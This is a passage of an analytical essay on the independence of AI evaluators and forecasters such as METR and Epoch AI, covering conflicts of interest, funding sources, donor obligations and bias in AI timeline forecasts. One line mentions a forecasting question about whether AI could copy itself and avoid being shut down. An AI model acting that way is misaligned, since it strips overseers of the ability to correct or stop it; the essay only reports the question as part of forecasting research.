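The reply about timing helps somewhat, although companies usually take time to arrange a board appointment. The point about the small field explains why the ties exist but doesn't show that they are harmless. It is more persuasive as a warning about the alternatives. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models, which would have a company's direct competitors judge it. Contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, but for paying clients.

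In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. Gyges cited METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR probably would too if it had to meet the same standard.

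Gyges also disputed METR's financial independence, arguing that the free model access METR accepts from AI companies is worth millions of dollars and is the companies' main product. Gyges's other objection was METR's connection to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders, according to Gyges, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly stopped depending on Coefficient Giving, but it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected that everyone had expected the money to end up at METR, but admitted to having no proof.

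Two further complaints would apply even to an evaluator with no conflicts of interest. The first is that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. The second is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges is clearly right about the second, and Amodei overstated the comparison with banking. But this doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, or that the public would be better off without them.

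In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) described a pattern among the organizations around METR in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which pay for evaluators who call themselves independent, and staff move freely between all three. One person he cited had advised OpenAI, run the AI program at a charity with roots in effective altruism, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute before starting an evaluation company. Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine the same structure with BP and Shell as the companies and "Carboniferous Giving" as the charity. He expected people to reply that some of the donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold theirs, but he thought such replies missed the point because the public would judge the structure, not individual intentions.

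The analogy is effective, but an oil company's charity would presumably want people to worry less about oil, while the donors behind METR mostly want people to worry more about AI. The donors' shares and stated beliefs often give them opposite interests. A reader still can't know which interest is stronger, and Bak-Coleman can make his point about public trust without showing that anyone has slanted a finding.

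### METR's outsider test and the AEF-1 standard

METR's main answer to complaints of this kind is its conflict-of-interest policy, which includes a test that Bak-Coleman quotes against METR. Staff should write down in full any potential conflicts among the people working on an assessment, and what those people contributed. They should then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if all of this were published. METR tries to mitigate the conflicts it finds and promises to disclose in its reports any that remain.

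This is a sensible test because it covers perception as well as actual bias and isn't limited to money. But it requires insiders to guess what an outsider would think. METR's staff know and like the colleague with the conflict, and they may picture a reasonable person who resembles themselves. A White House official who distrusts effective altruism would probably give a different answer. METR could publish the full description of each conflict and let outsiders decide, but its staff would lose a good deal of privacy.

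METR also uses AEF-1, a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to December 4, 2025. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions with a checklist for each evaluation. For example, the company whose system is being evaluated must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. METR was an early adopter and used the standard for a report in May 2026.

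AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter in September, which Kokotajlo and a member of METR's policy staff signed. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the leading AI companies. It also asked companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Companies could still redact, but only through a time-limited process and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. That last exception is wide enough that Anthropic could probably defend many of its November redactions.

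People involved in AEF-1 pointed Bak-Coleman to it after his first essay, and it didn't impress him. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, alleged five gaps:

- *Past and future jobs.* The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time as they evaluate it. It doesn't ask about a job they recently left, past consulting or a pending offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks researchers about the previous 48 months.
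- *Competitors.* AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation, but not expressly by that company's rivals.
- *Family, friends and colleagues.* Bak-Coleman considers the rules on these ties too soft.
- *Future access.* An evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.
- *Donors.* An evaluator's donors may hold stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them.

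The gap about jobs is the best documented, and two of Bak-Coleman's examples come from METR. One person working on the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention his earlier job.

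Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures in the assessment, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. This counts against AEF-1 but partly in favor of METR. Cunningham's earlier job was not secret either, but a reader of the checklist would have had to look for it elsewhere. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts might cover both cases, but it leaves the evaluator to decide whether they do. The forum could fix this by adding a specific question about such cases, which would take only a sentence or two.

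### The aim, the money or the friendships

The term "effective altruism" refers to a set of beliefs, a source of money and a circle of friends. People who say METR is too close to effective altruism may object to any of these, and each objection needs a different remedy.

The critics expect different mistakes. Someone who dislikes METR's beliefs presumably expects its reports to be too alarming. Gyges and Bak-Coleman fear that evaluators will be too gentle with companies whose staff and investors they know. Both could be right if METR exaggerated the danger of AI in general while favoring Anthropic, the company closest to its own circle. In its review of the early warning threshold, METR called the risk low but still questioned Anthropic's judgment, which fits neither suspicion very well.

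Gyges and Bak-Coleman hardly object to METR's safety aim. Nearly all their arguments would still apply if its staff stopped worrying about AI but kept the same donors and friends, so declaring neutrality wouldn't have protected METR from most of these attacks. Neutral organizations can face the same objections. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Epoch AI, which takes no side on acceleration, has income from AI companies and investments of its own.

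Public methods and a second evaluator with different beliefs are the right remedy for people who object to the safety aim. ErnestScribbler could test the time-horizon trend without knowing anything about METR's donors or friends. Where the evidence must stay secret, the forum's proposal for several evaluators would help, because a skeptic and a worrier could examine the same material and report where they disagree.

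Funding is harder to fix because so much of it comes from the same sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that companies published about their models. The companies ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. Funding for outside evaluators came from a small set of recurring sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain. That funding may also become more dependent on AI companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned.

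METR refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. This rule would exclude a donation from an Anthropic founder who still works there, but it may not exclude a grant from a foundation that the founder funded but didn't control. To address this, METR could publish its large donors' holdings in AI companies. A more ambitious solution would be to have someone else distribute the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

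Donations from AI investors are a concern when an organization publishes a trend figure, even if the donors are sincere about safety. A steeply rising time horizon makes AI look dangerous and AI companies look valuable. A donor who wants to warn people and also owns AI shares could welcome a steep line for both reasons, so the two interests wouldn't balance each other. Outsiders' ability to recompute the line is therefore especially valuable.

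Neither open data nor new donors would address conflicts of interest that come from friendships. The usual remedies are waiting periods after a job and recusal, which keeps people with a conflict out of the decision. Strict rules could harm an organization of about 35 people, since they might exclude those who best understand how the company works. Bak-Coleman cites with approval a milder rule from American heart associations, which lets an expert with ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. At METR, a former Anthropic employee could similarly explain the company's systems to colleagues and leave the conclusions to them. Gyges suggested that METR also hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, so that at least someone outside METR would apply the outsider test.

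Access to unreleased models is a separate problem that METR can't solve by itself. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with ending its financial dependence on AI companies, but points out that any organization testing models before release needs the companies' permission. The forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings. A company could ignore that request, so evaluators would need a binding contract or a law that protects their access. Forecasters who use only released models and public data don't need anyone's permission, but they learn about new capabilities later than the companies do.

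## What donors for risk reduction are owed

METR's critics fear that it serves its donors too well. The loudest complaint about Epoch AI has been nearly the opposite, that it let down the people who funded it because they were worried about AI. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what Epoch promised those donors, and on whether accepting money meant to reduce risk creates unwritten duties.

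### What the funders asked for

In June 2022 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Epoch $1.96 million. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022), lists the money under "potential risks from advanced AI" but describes Epoch only as an organization that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts transformative AI. Open Philanthropy described its $6.9 million grant of 2023 in much the same way, adding that Epoch's forecasts would help people foresee the economic effects of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* also lists $70,000 for improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark under the same heading.

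None of these descriptions requires Epoch to slow AI down, warn the public or avoid helping developers. The heading shows why the funder was interested, but the funder was paying for the work described. Similarly, a health charity might file a grant for a census under disease prevention, but the statisticians' job would still be to carry out the census.

The funder's general strategy fits this reading. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* lists giving society a better view of AI's capabilities and risks as one way to reduce worst-case risks. Epoch can help with that without taking a side on acceleration, although it has supplied far more information about capabilities than about risks.

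Sevilla told his critic in their online exchange that he thought Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence for its staff's own models of AI progress. He said two senior people there had particularly praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress because they could use it directly. He thought the funder also wanted evidence policymakers could understand on topics such as a "software singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software. He said Epoch had complete editorial control and had turned down topics that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested.

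Sevilla had an interest in describing the relationship this way, but his account is believable. A funder that uses forecasts to decide where to send hundreds of millions of dollars has little use for a forecaster that tells it what it already thinks. So a donor who cares only about safety can still want a neutral forecaster.

### Grants before and after April 2025

Epoch AI lists these donations of $70,000 or more:

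| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI |
| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | $100,000 | General support |
| April 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $4,132,488 | General support |
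| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $8,500,000 | General support |
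| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not given | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | General support |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing budget |
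| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | General support |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | General support |

The date of the $4.1 million grant is uncertain. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates it to February 2025 rather than April 2024 in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025). Both dates are before the Mechanize founders announced their startup on April 17, 2025.

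Coefficient Giving had given Epoch about $21.8 million by the end of April 2025. It has given about $26.1 million since then, most of it in one grant in October 2026. The first total includes an $8.5 million grant that Epoch dates only to April 2025, the month of the Mechanize announcement. If the funder approved that grant after the announcement, it has given about $34.6 million since the announcement. Over the whole period, Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the listed donations for which Epoch gives an amount.

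Chris Leong, who criticized Mechanize on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the company's founding was quite likely to make it harder for Epoch to raise money. The opposite happened with Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving. The donor had other work it could fund. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), it argued that efforts to reduce the risks were still profoundly underfunded.

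By October 2026, the funder could read Epoch's declaration of neutrality, Sevilla's personal opinions and much angry commentary about both. Its grant is strong evidence that it now accepts a neutral Epoch, but weaker evidence about what it expected in 2022. A funder that felt badly treated might still give Epoch money, because few other organizations do the same work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund first appeared on Epoch's list in 2026 and has since given $646,000. That is a modest endorsement from a fund that recommended $34.3 million in one round the year before, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund says it hopes the grants in its main 2026 track will support fairness, freedom and other values essential to humanity's future, an aim broad enough to include a neutral forecaster. It recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder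 of Skype who had also given to Epoch himself. Tallinn has said that the fund's debates keep returning to whether a grant will do good or harm, so he presumably already knew that research on AI progress can help the people building AI.

None of this shows what small donors think. Someone who sent Epoch $500 in 2023 had no meetings with Sevilla and no later grant to withhold. The FrontierMath contractor pointed out that other people contribute by accepting lower pay than they would from a company. In 2022 Epoch offered $60,000 for entry-level jobs and $80,000 for senior ones. Coefficient Giving can forgive Epoch only on its own behalf, not on behalf of these donors and workers.

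### The charge of betrayal

The angriest accusations were against the people who left to found Mechanize. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum told Matthew Barnett that he had taken safety money from people who wanted to slow AI down and was now allegedly using the results to speed it up. Leong agreed that Mechanize had done harm but objected that this misdescribed the funders. The critic then changed the wording to say that the funders wanted to study trends in AI capabilities to make AI safer.

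The correction weakens the charge a good deal. Founding Mechanize would have reversed the donors' purpose if they had paid Barnett to slow AI down, but if they had paid him to study trends, he had done what they paid for. Barnett denied the remaining claim, that Mechanize was using Epoch's results, and nobody supported it with evidence. The critic also suspected that Barnett's knowledge of trends had helped him see that a startup would be profitable. It probably had, but any investor could have learned much the same from Epoch's published work.

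Barnett replied that people change jobs and opinions all the time, and that it was absurd to bind him permanently to the views of his former employer's donors. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary contained no condition about slowing AI down.

Another participant answered that the duty need not be permanent. Suppose a young lawyer spends several years at an environmental charity that pays for her training and helps her build a reputation, then goes straight to a well-paid job at a timber company. Many people would think she had treated the charity badly, even if she broke no contract. Governments often restrict what officials can do for a while after they leave, partly to avoid the appearance of misconduct.

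The example shows that duties of this kind are part of ordinary morality. It fits Mechanize less well, because an environmental charity openly opposes much of what timber companies do, whereas Epoch had never said it opposed faster AI. The participant who proposed the example said he would probably clear Barnett of wrongdoing.

Tamay Besiroglu's case is somewhat different because he co-founded Epoch. The critic who had accused Barnett later thought Epoch's founders might deserve more of the blame, for either misrepresenting the organization or hiring badly. It makes sense to hold founders to a higher standard than ordinary researchers, since founders usually decide what to tell donors. But the critic did not identify anything false that Besiroglu had told donors.

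### Four possible grounds for a duty

People in these arguments often talked past one another because they had different sources of obligation in mind:

- *Written terms* are the conditions in a grant agreement or contract.
- *Fundraising statements* are what an organization tells possible donors about its aims and conduct.
- *Known assumptions* are beliefs that the organization knows its donors hold and does nothing to correct.
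- *Community membership* brings the expectations of a group whose trust, advice and recruits the organization has used.

Written terms are the easiest to enforce, and there is no sign that Epoch or the Mechanize founders broke any. The public grant descriptions are only a few sentences long, so the full agreements could contain other terms, but Coefficient Giving has not complained of a breach. One forum participant said that if funders were worried about the opinions of Epoch's staff, it was partly up to them to ask or to demand some guarantee. This is a good defense of an organization that never claimed to share its funders' opinions, but it would not excuse one that had misled them.

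Epoch's fundraising statements support its critics slightly more. In its February 2023 appeal, Epoch said it wanted to enable better governance of the transition to advanced AI, partly by studying "which levers can be used to influence AI progress". A reader worried about AI might have taken this to mean ways to slow progress, though the wording also covers ways to speed it up.

A disappointed donor could point to a firmer statement by a staff member in the comments under Epoch's 2022 launch announcement. The staff member said that any employee could object to a planned publication, and that Epoch would not publish it if the staff concluded it would do more harm than good. If the staff couldn't agree, they would consult trusted partners. The staff member also accepted that Epoch had a responsibility to be mindful of how its work could cause harm.

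This committed Epoch to a procedure rather than a result, so publishing something that sped up AI did not necessarily break the commitment. But donors could fairly expect Epoch either to keep following the procedure or to announce that it had stopped. They could also ask whether anyone followed it before OpenAI got the FrontierMath problems and most of the solutions. Sevilla has defended FrontierMath as a worthwhile trade-off, which suggests that Epoch's managers at least considered the harm.

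An organization can also have duties to donors because of what it leaves unsaid. An art dealer who knows that a customer has mistaken a copy for an original shouldn't keep quiet and take the money, even if he never called it an original. One participant thought that because Epoch raised funds and hired on the Effective Altruism Forum without a disclaimer, readers could reasonably assume that it broadly shared their concerns about AI.

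This argument is weak for Coefficient Giving, whose staff advised Epoch, discussed its papers and suggested topics, and so had ample opportunity to learn what its researchers believed. It is stronger for a forum reader who gave a small sum in 2023. Sevilla said he had tried to be open about his growing doubts, but that he changed his mind often and explaining every change took a lot of time. Adding a line to the fundraising appeal to say that the staff disagreed about AI risk would have taken very little time. Epoch now states this disagreement prominently, so anyone who has given since June 2025 has much less reason to feel misled.

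Leong's own argument relied on community membership. He thought forecasting organizations benefit from hiring people with a range of opinions, and that everyone benefits when information is shared freely with these organizations. Both depend on trust. If employees who are less worried about AI risk use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom", he argued, other people will share less and funders will hesitate to support mixed teams. He called this a "burning of the commons", meaning that a few people had used up shared trust.

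The harm Leong described is plausible, but it is harder to show that the founders owed the community anything, since they had never pretended to accept its usual arguments about risk. One reader thought Epoch couldn't welcome diverse opinions and also expect people not to act on them. Another replied that plenty of people who are unsure when advanced AI will arrive, or who put the risk of extinction as low as one in a thousand, still wouldn't want to speed up AI development. An employer could find varied opinions among such people, though it would miss those who think acceleration is good.

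Critics who spoke of "betrayal" may also have had a simpler complaint, that Mechanize is dangerous. A participant in the forum discussion said that if Epoch's staff had broken a promise, it would be wrong whichever side they then joined, but that critics seemed to object mainly to the side. Few people, if any, accused Marius Hobbhahn of betraying Epoch's donors when he left to start Apollo Research. Leong could answer that Apollo serves those donors' purpose and Mechanize doesn't. But then the duty comes from what Epoch knew its donors wanted, and membership of a community adds little to it. People who think Mechanize is dangerous can say so without proving a betrayal.

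### Returning unspent money

In 2023, Epoch asked for $6.07 million to fund two years of work, ending in September 2025. One forum participant pointed out that Epoch might therefore still have been spending safety donors' money after its views had changed. If those donors would have given less in advance had they known its views would change, the participant argued, Epoch might have a moral duty to return the remaining money or pass it on to another organization. The participant compared Epoch to a progressive advocacy group that moves toward the center, which shouldn't use progressives' money to campaign for its new position.

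The same participant recognized that Epoch's case was weaker. Any change at Epoch was smaller, and donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for. It is also unclear whether Epoch had changed its views at all, since Sevilla had grown more skeptical of the risks but the organization had no official position. Another participant asked whether 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that had shifted its focus to AI, would then owe refunds to people who had supported its earlier work. If charities had to repay donors after every change of emphasis, they would be discouraged from learning.

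The sum involved was probably small. The budget in the 2023 appeal implies spending of roughly $1.6 million from the Mechanize announcement to the end of September 2025. Open Philanthropy had given more than the entire two-year target within two months of the appeal, so most of any refund would presumably have gone to a funder that was about to give Epoch far more. Offering refunds to small donors would have made more sense, because it would have cost little and those who accepted would have had the best claim to the money.

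For future grants, donors and forecasters could agree in advance what happens if the organization changes direction. The participant who proposed the refund thought this mattered more in AI than in malaria prevention, because AI changes quickly, so a recipient's opinions are more likely to shift before it spends the money. Donors could instead make shorter grants, but an organization that has to ask for money every year will find it harder to refuse a funder's suggestions. A better grant agreement would require Epoch to tell donors promptly if it adopted or dropped a position on acceleration, and let them redirect any unspent money. This clause should not apply to individual findings, or donors could punish Epoch for results they disliked.

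### Paying clients and AI stocks

AI companies and investment firms also pay for Epoch's work, so safety donors aren't the only people with a claim on its attention. In 2026 Google DeepMind had it evaluate an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, and it worked for OpenAI on a tool for checking solutions to open mathematics problems. It also did a small benchmark pilot with Anthropic in 2024, and it wrote a report with the Electric Power Research Institute on the energy needed to train AI.

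Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidize its clients, and it puts any profit back into its mission, mainly its public research. Both rules should matter to people who donate to reduce the risks of AI. Their money would help pay for OpenAI's testing if Epoch charged OpenAI too little, whereas any profit from OpenAI's fees helps pay for research that everyone can read.

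Clients such as OpenAI and Google threaten neutrality in a different way than safety donors do, because they care a great deal about which of them scores higher on a mathematics test, and a safety donor has no obvious reason to. Working for several rivals offers some protection, because favoring one would anger the others, but all of them may like benchmarks that make AI in general look impressive.

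The commercial work has also caused the clearest known harm so far, the secrecy over FrontierMath, whereas Sevilla says he could refuse Open Philanthropy's suggestions. But a donor that supplies nearly all of an organization's donations can influence it without asking for anything. Employees may avoid a topic because they can imagine the funder's reaction, and that influence wouldn't appear in any contract.

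Epoch holds its semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares should rise if AI advances very quickly, giving Epoch more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, and buying existing shares from another investor gives the companies no new money. But Epoch takes no side on acceleration, and the shares give it a financial interest in AI companies doing well. Investors also read its reports to decide what to buy.

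The financial incentive from owning AI stocks is probably small compared with the incentive from grants. Suppose Epoch had $5 million invested, with a fifth of it in AI stocks. A 10% rise in those stocks would earn it $100,000, less than half a percent of Coefficient Giving's grant in October 2026. Few people would risk their reputation for that amount. The investments look worse than their likely effect, and Epoch could make them look better by promising not to trade shortly before publishing a report that might move share prices.

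Outsiders can't properly compare Epoch's donations with its other funding, because Epoch gives dollar amounts for nearly all its large donations but none for its clients or its shares. A reader can work out that Coefficient Giving dominates the donations, but not whether OpenAI pays for 2% of Epoch's budget or 20%. If Epoch published its yearly income from AI companies as a single total, readers could see how much of the budget those companies cover together, without learning what any one client pays.

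## Whether staff views bend the estimates

A forecaster with no shares or grant to protect can still favor one answer because of their existing beliefs about AI. Sevilla thinks a staff with varied opinions forecasts better. The founding of Mechanize convinced some of Epoch's critics that organizations like Epoch should instead hire people who share their values. Which view is right depends on how much a forecaster's beliefs change the published number, and at which step.

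### Where beliefs enter a forecast

To predict a date, a forecaster has to choose a trend to extrapolate. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for Epoch's newsletter, Erdil (2025) asked when AI would be able to do all the work that people can do remotely. He estimated that this work pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide and treated that as the revenue AI would have to reach. He mostly extrapolated from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia.

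| Trend | Time until AI does all remote work |
|---|---|
| Labor's share of the US economy | A century or longer |
| Nvidia's revenue, growing by a constant percentage | 7 to 8 years |
| Nvidia's revenue, growing by a constant dollar amount | Centuries |
| Nvidia's revenue, with the growth rate falling about 30% at each doubling | Decades |

The last three rows all use Nvidia's accounts. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by about $20 billion every quarter, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, it would take 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this was far too pessimistic and that constant percentage growth was too optimistic, so he chose something in between, with a median of about 20 years.

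He expected a slowdown because internet companies had gone through one. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, about ten times in all, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Someone who thinks AI will be unlike any earlier industry can reject that comparison, and more data on Nvidia won't settle the disagreement until we see whether growth slows.

Forecasters also disagree about bottlenecks. Many forecasters with short timelines assume that AI will automate AI research first, and that large numbers of artificial researchers will then speed up everything else. Erdil thought researchers also need computing power for experiments and data from the real world, so adding more researchers would soon stop helping. He put the chance of a tenfold acceleration of this kind within a decade at only 10%, but conceded that his arguments on this point were "not very strong."

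The AI Futures Project's forecasters have to make similar choices. In their summer 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model based on "coding uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace the programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. With those values, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or about 21 months.

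The evidence for the starting value of uplift was poor. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4, which was probably too high. With everything else unchanged, the model gives 13 months if the starting value is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is reasonable, but he reached it by deciding how far to trust each source, and someone who distrusts AI companies more could get a date two years later without making a mistake.

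Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose such numbers. They tried to choose the numbers without looking at the resulting dates, although Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his own uplift values. This is a good precaution, but people who have worked on timelines for years can often guess roughly what date a number will produce. Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and METR's time horizons, gave him almost the same date. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had supplied the estimates for each method.

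### What *AI 2027* took from Epoch

*AI 2027* relied heavily on Epoch's research, according to Sevilla. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to reaching superintelligence during 2027, whereas Sevilla's median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045.

Much of this 18-year gap comes from comparing different things. Sevilla's date covers physical work, which requires building robots. In *AI in 2040*, from September 2025, Sevilla and Epoch's head of data, Yafah Edelman, gave 2034 and 2035 as the most likely years for AI to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people. One of them gave a 90% range that started in 2027. *AI 2027* was a scenario, and not all of its writers expected events to move that fast. Lifland has given a median of about 2031 for artificial general intelligence. So on roughly comparable milestones, he and the two Epoch researchers were only a few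 years apart.

The remaining disagreement was mainly about experiments. Sevilla and Edelman expected better algorithms to depend on ever larger experiments, so progress would slow when companies could no longer expand their computing power as quickly. They agreed that if researchers could manage without large experiments, the ending of *AI 2027* would look basically correct. Epoch can measure how fast computing power has grown, but not what a thousand times as many researchers would achieve with only slightly more of it, because nobody has tried.

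The AI Futures Project still builds on Epoch's figures. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues estimate that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when AI could replace its programmers. Because that guess is theirs and not Epoch's, Sevilla can endorse his organization's data and still reject the date they forecast.

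### Beliefs about risk and beliefs about dates

Supporters of faster AI at Epoch disagreed about timelines, which suggests that people don't simply choose timelines to suit their wishes. In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett debated each other in *Disagreements on AGI timelines* as the colleagues with the longest and shortest timelines, which differed by a factor of two or three, and weeks later they announced Mechanize together.

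People who worry about AI also disagree about dates. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to be about three times as far away as the other forecasters expected. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, the median estimates for automating nearly all remote jobs were 4 years from Kokotajlo, 13 from Cotra and 40 from Erdil. By April 2025 Erdil had cut his estimate for a similar milestone to about 20 years, which someone defending a fixed conclusion would be unlikely to do.

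These few people show that someone's values don't determine their timeline, but the two could still be correlated in a larger group. Even if they were, it wouldn't be clear which caused the other, since expecting superhuman AI in two years is a good reason to worry about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked at the connection more closely by making people who disagreed about the risk work together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in spring 2023 and which the institute published in 2024. It had 22 participants:

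- Eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them.
- Eleven "skeptics," of whom nine were superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) and two were specialists.

Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for "cruxes," questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much.

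Their forecasts of AI's abilities were much closer. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. This is encouraging for an organization that only forecasts capabilities, because its staff could disagree about danger by a factor of more than a hundred and still produce similar numbers. But 2100 is so distant that people who expect such AI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2090 can both give it a 90% chance. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

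The institute traced part of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A forecaster has to rely on assumptions like these when deciding where to stop extrapolating a trend.

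More data would have helped surprisingly little. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This matters for an organization whose staff all think alike, because each person would mostly be watching colleagues who already agreed with them.

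One reader of the study reasonably worried that the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters have a milder motive in the other direction, since they built their reputations partly by doubting dramatic predictions. The project can't show which group is closer to the truth. It also doesn't show what experts in general believe, because the organizers picked participants for their disagreement.

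### Forecasts that people have scored

Scores are better evidence of bias than motives are. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

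The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risk of various catastrophes. So on these questions, worried people forecast about as well as unworried ones. But only some of the 38 questions concerned AI. Others covered topics such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so the combined results could hide a bias specific to AI.

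The AI questions themselves show a clear lean toward underestimating progress. The institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
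| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better here, but the four results were hardly independent, because faster progress in language models would improve all of them. Specialists in climate technology were too optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32, and the true figure was 0.01. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in carbon capture, so the specialists' success with AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

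Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a newer survey. Epoch wrote it with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which organized the survey. Most respondents were worried about AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly.

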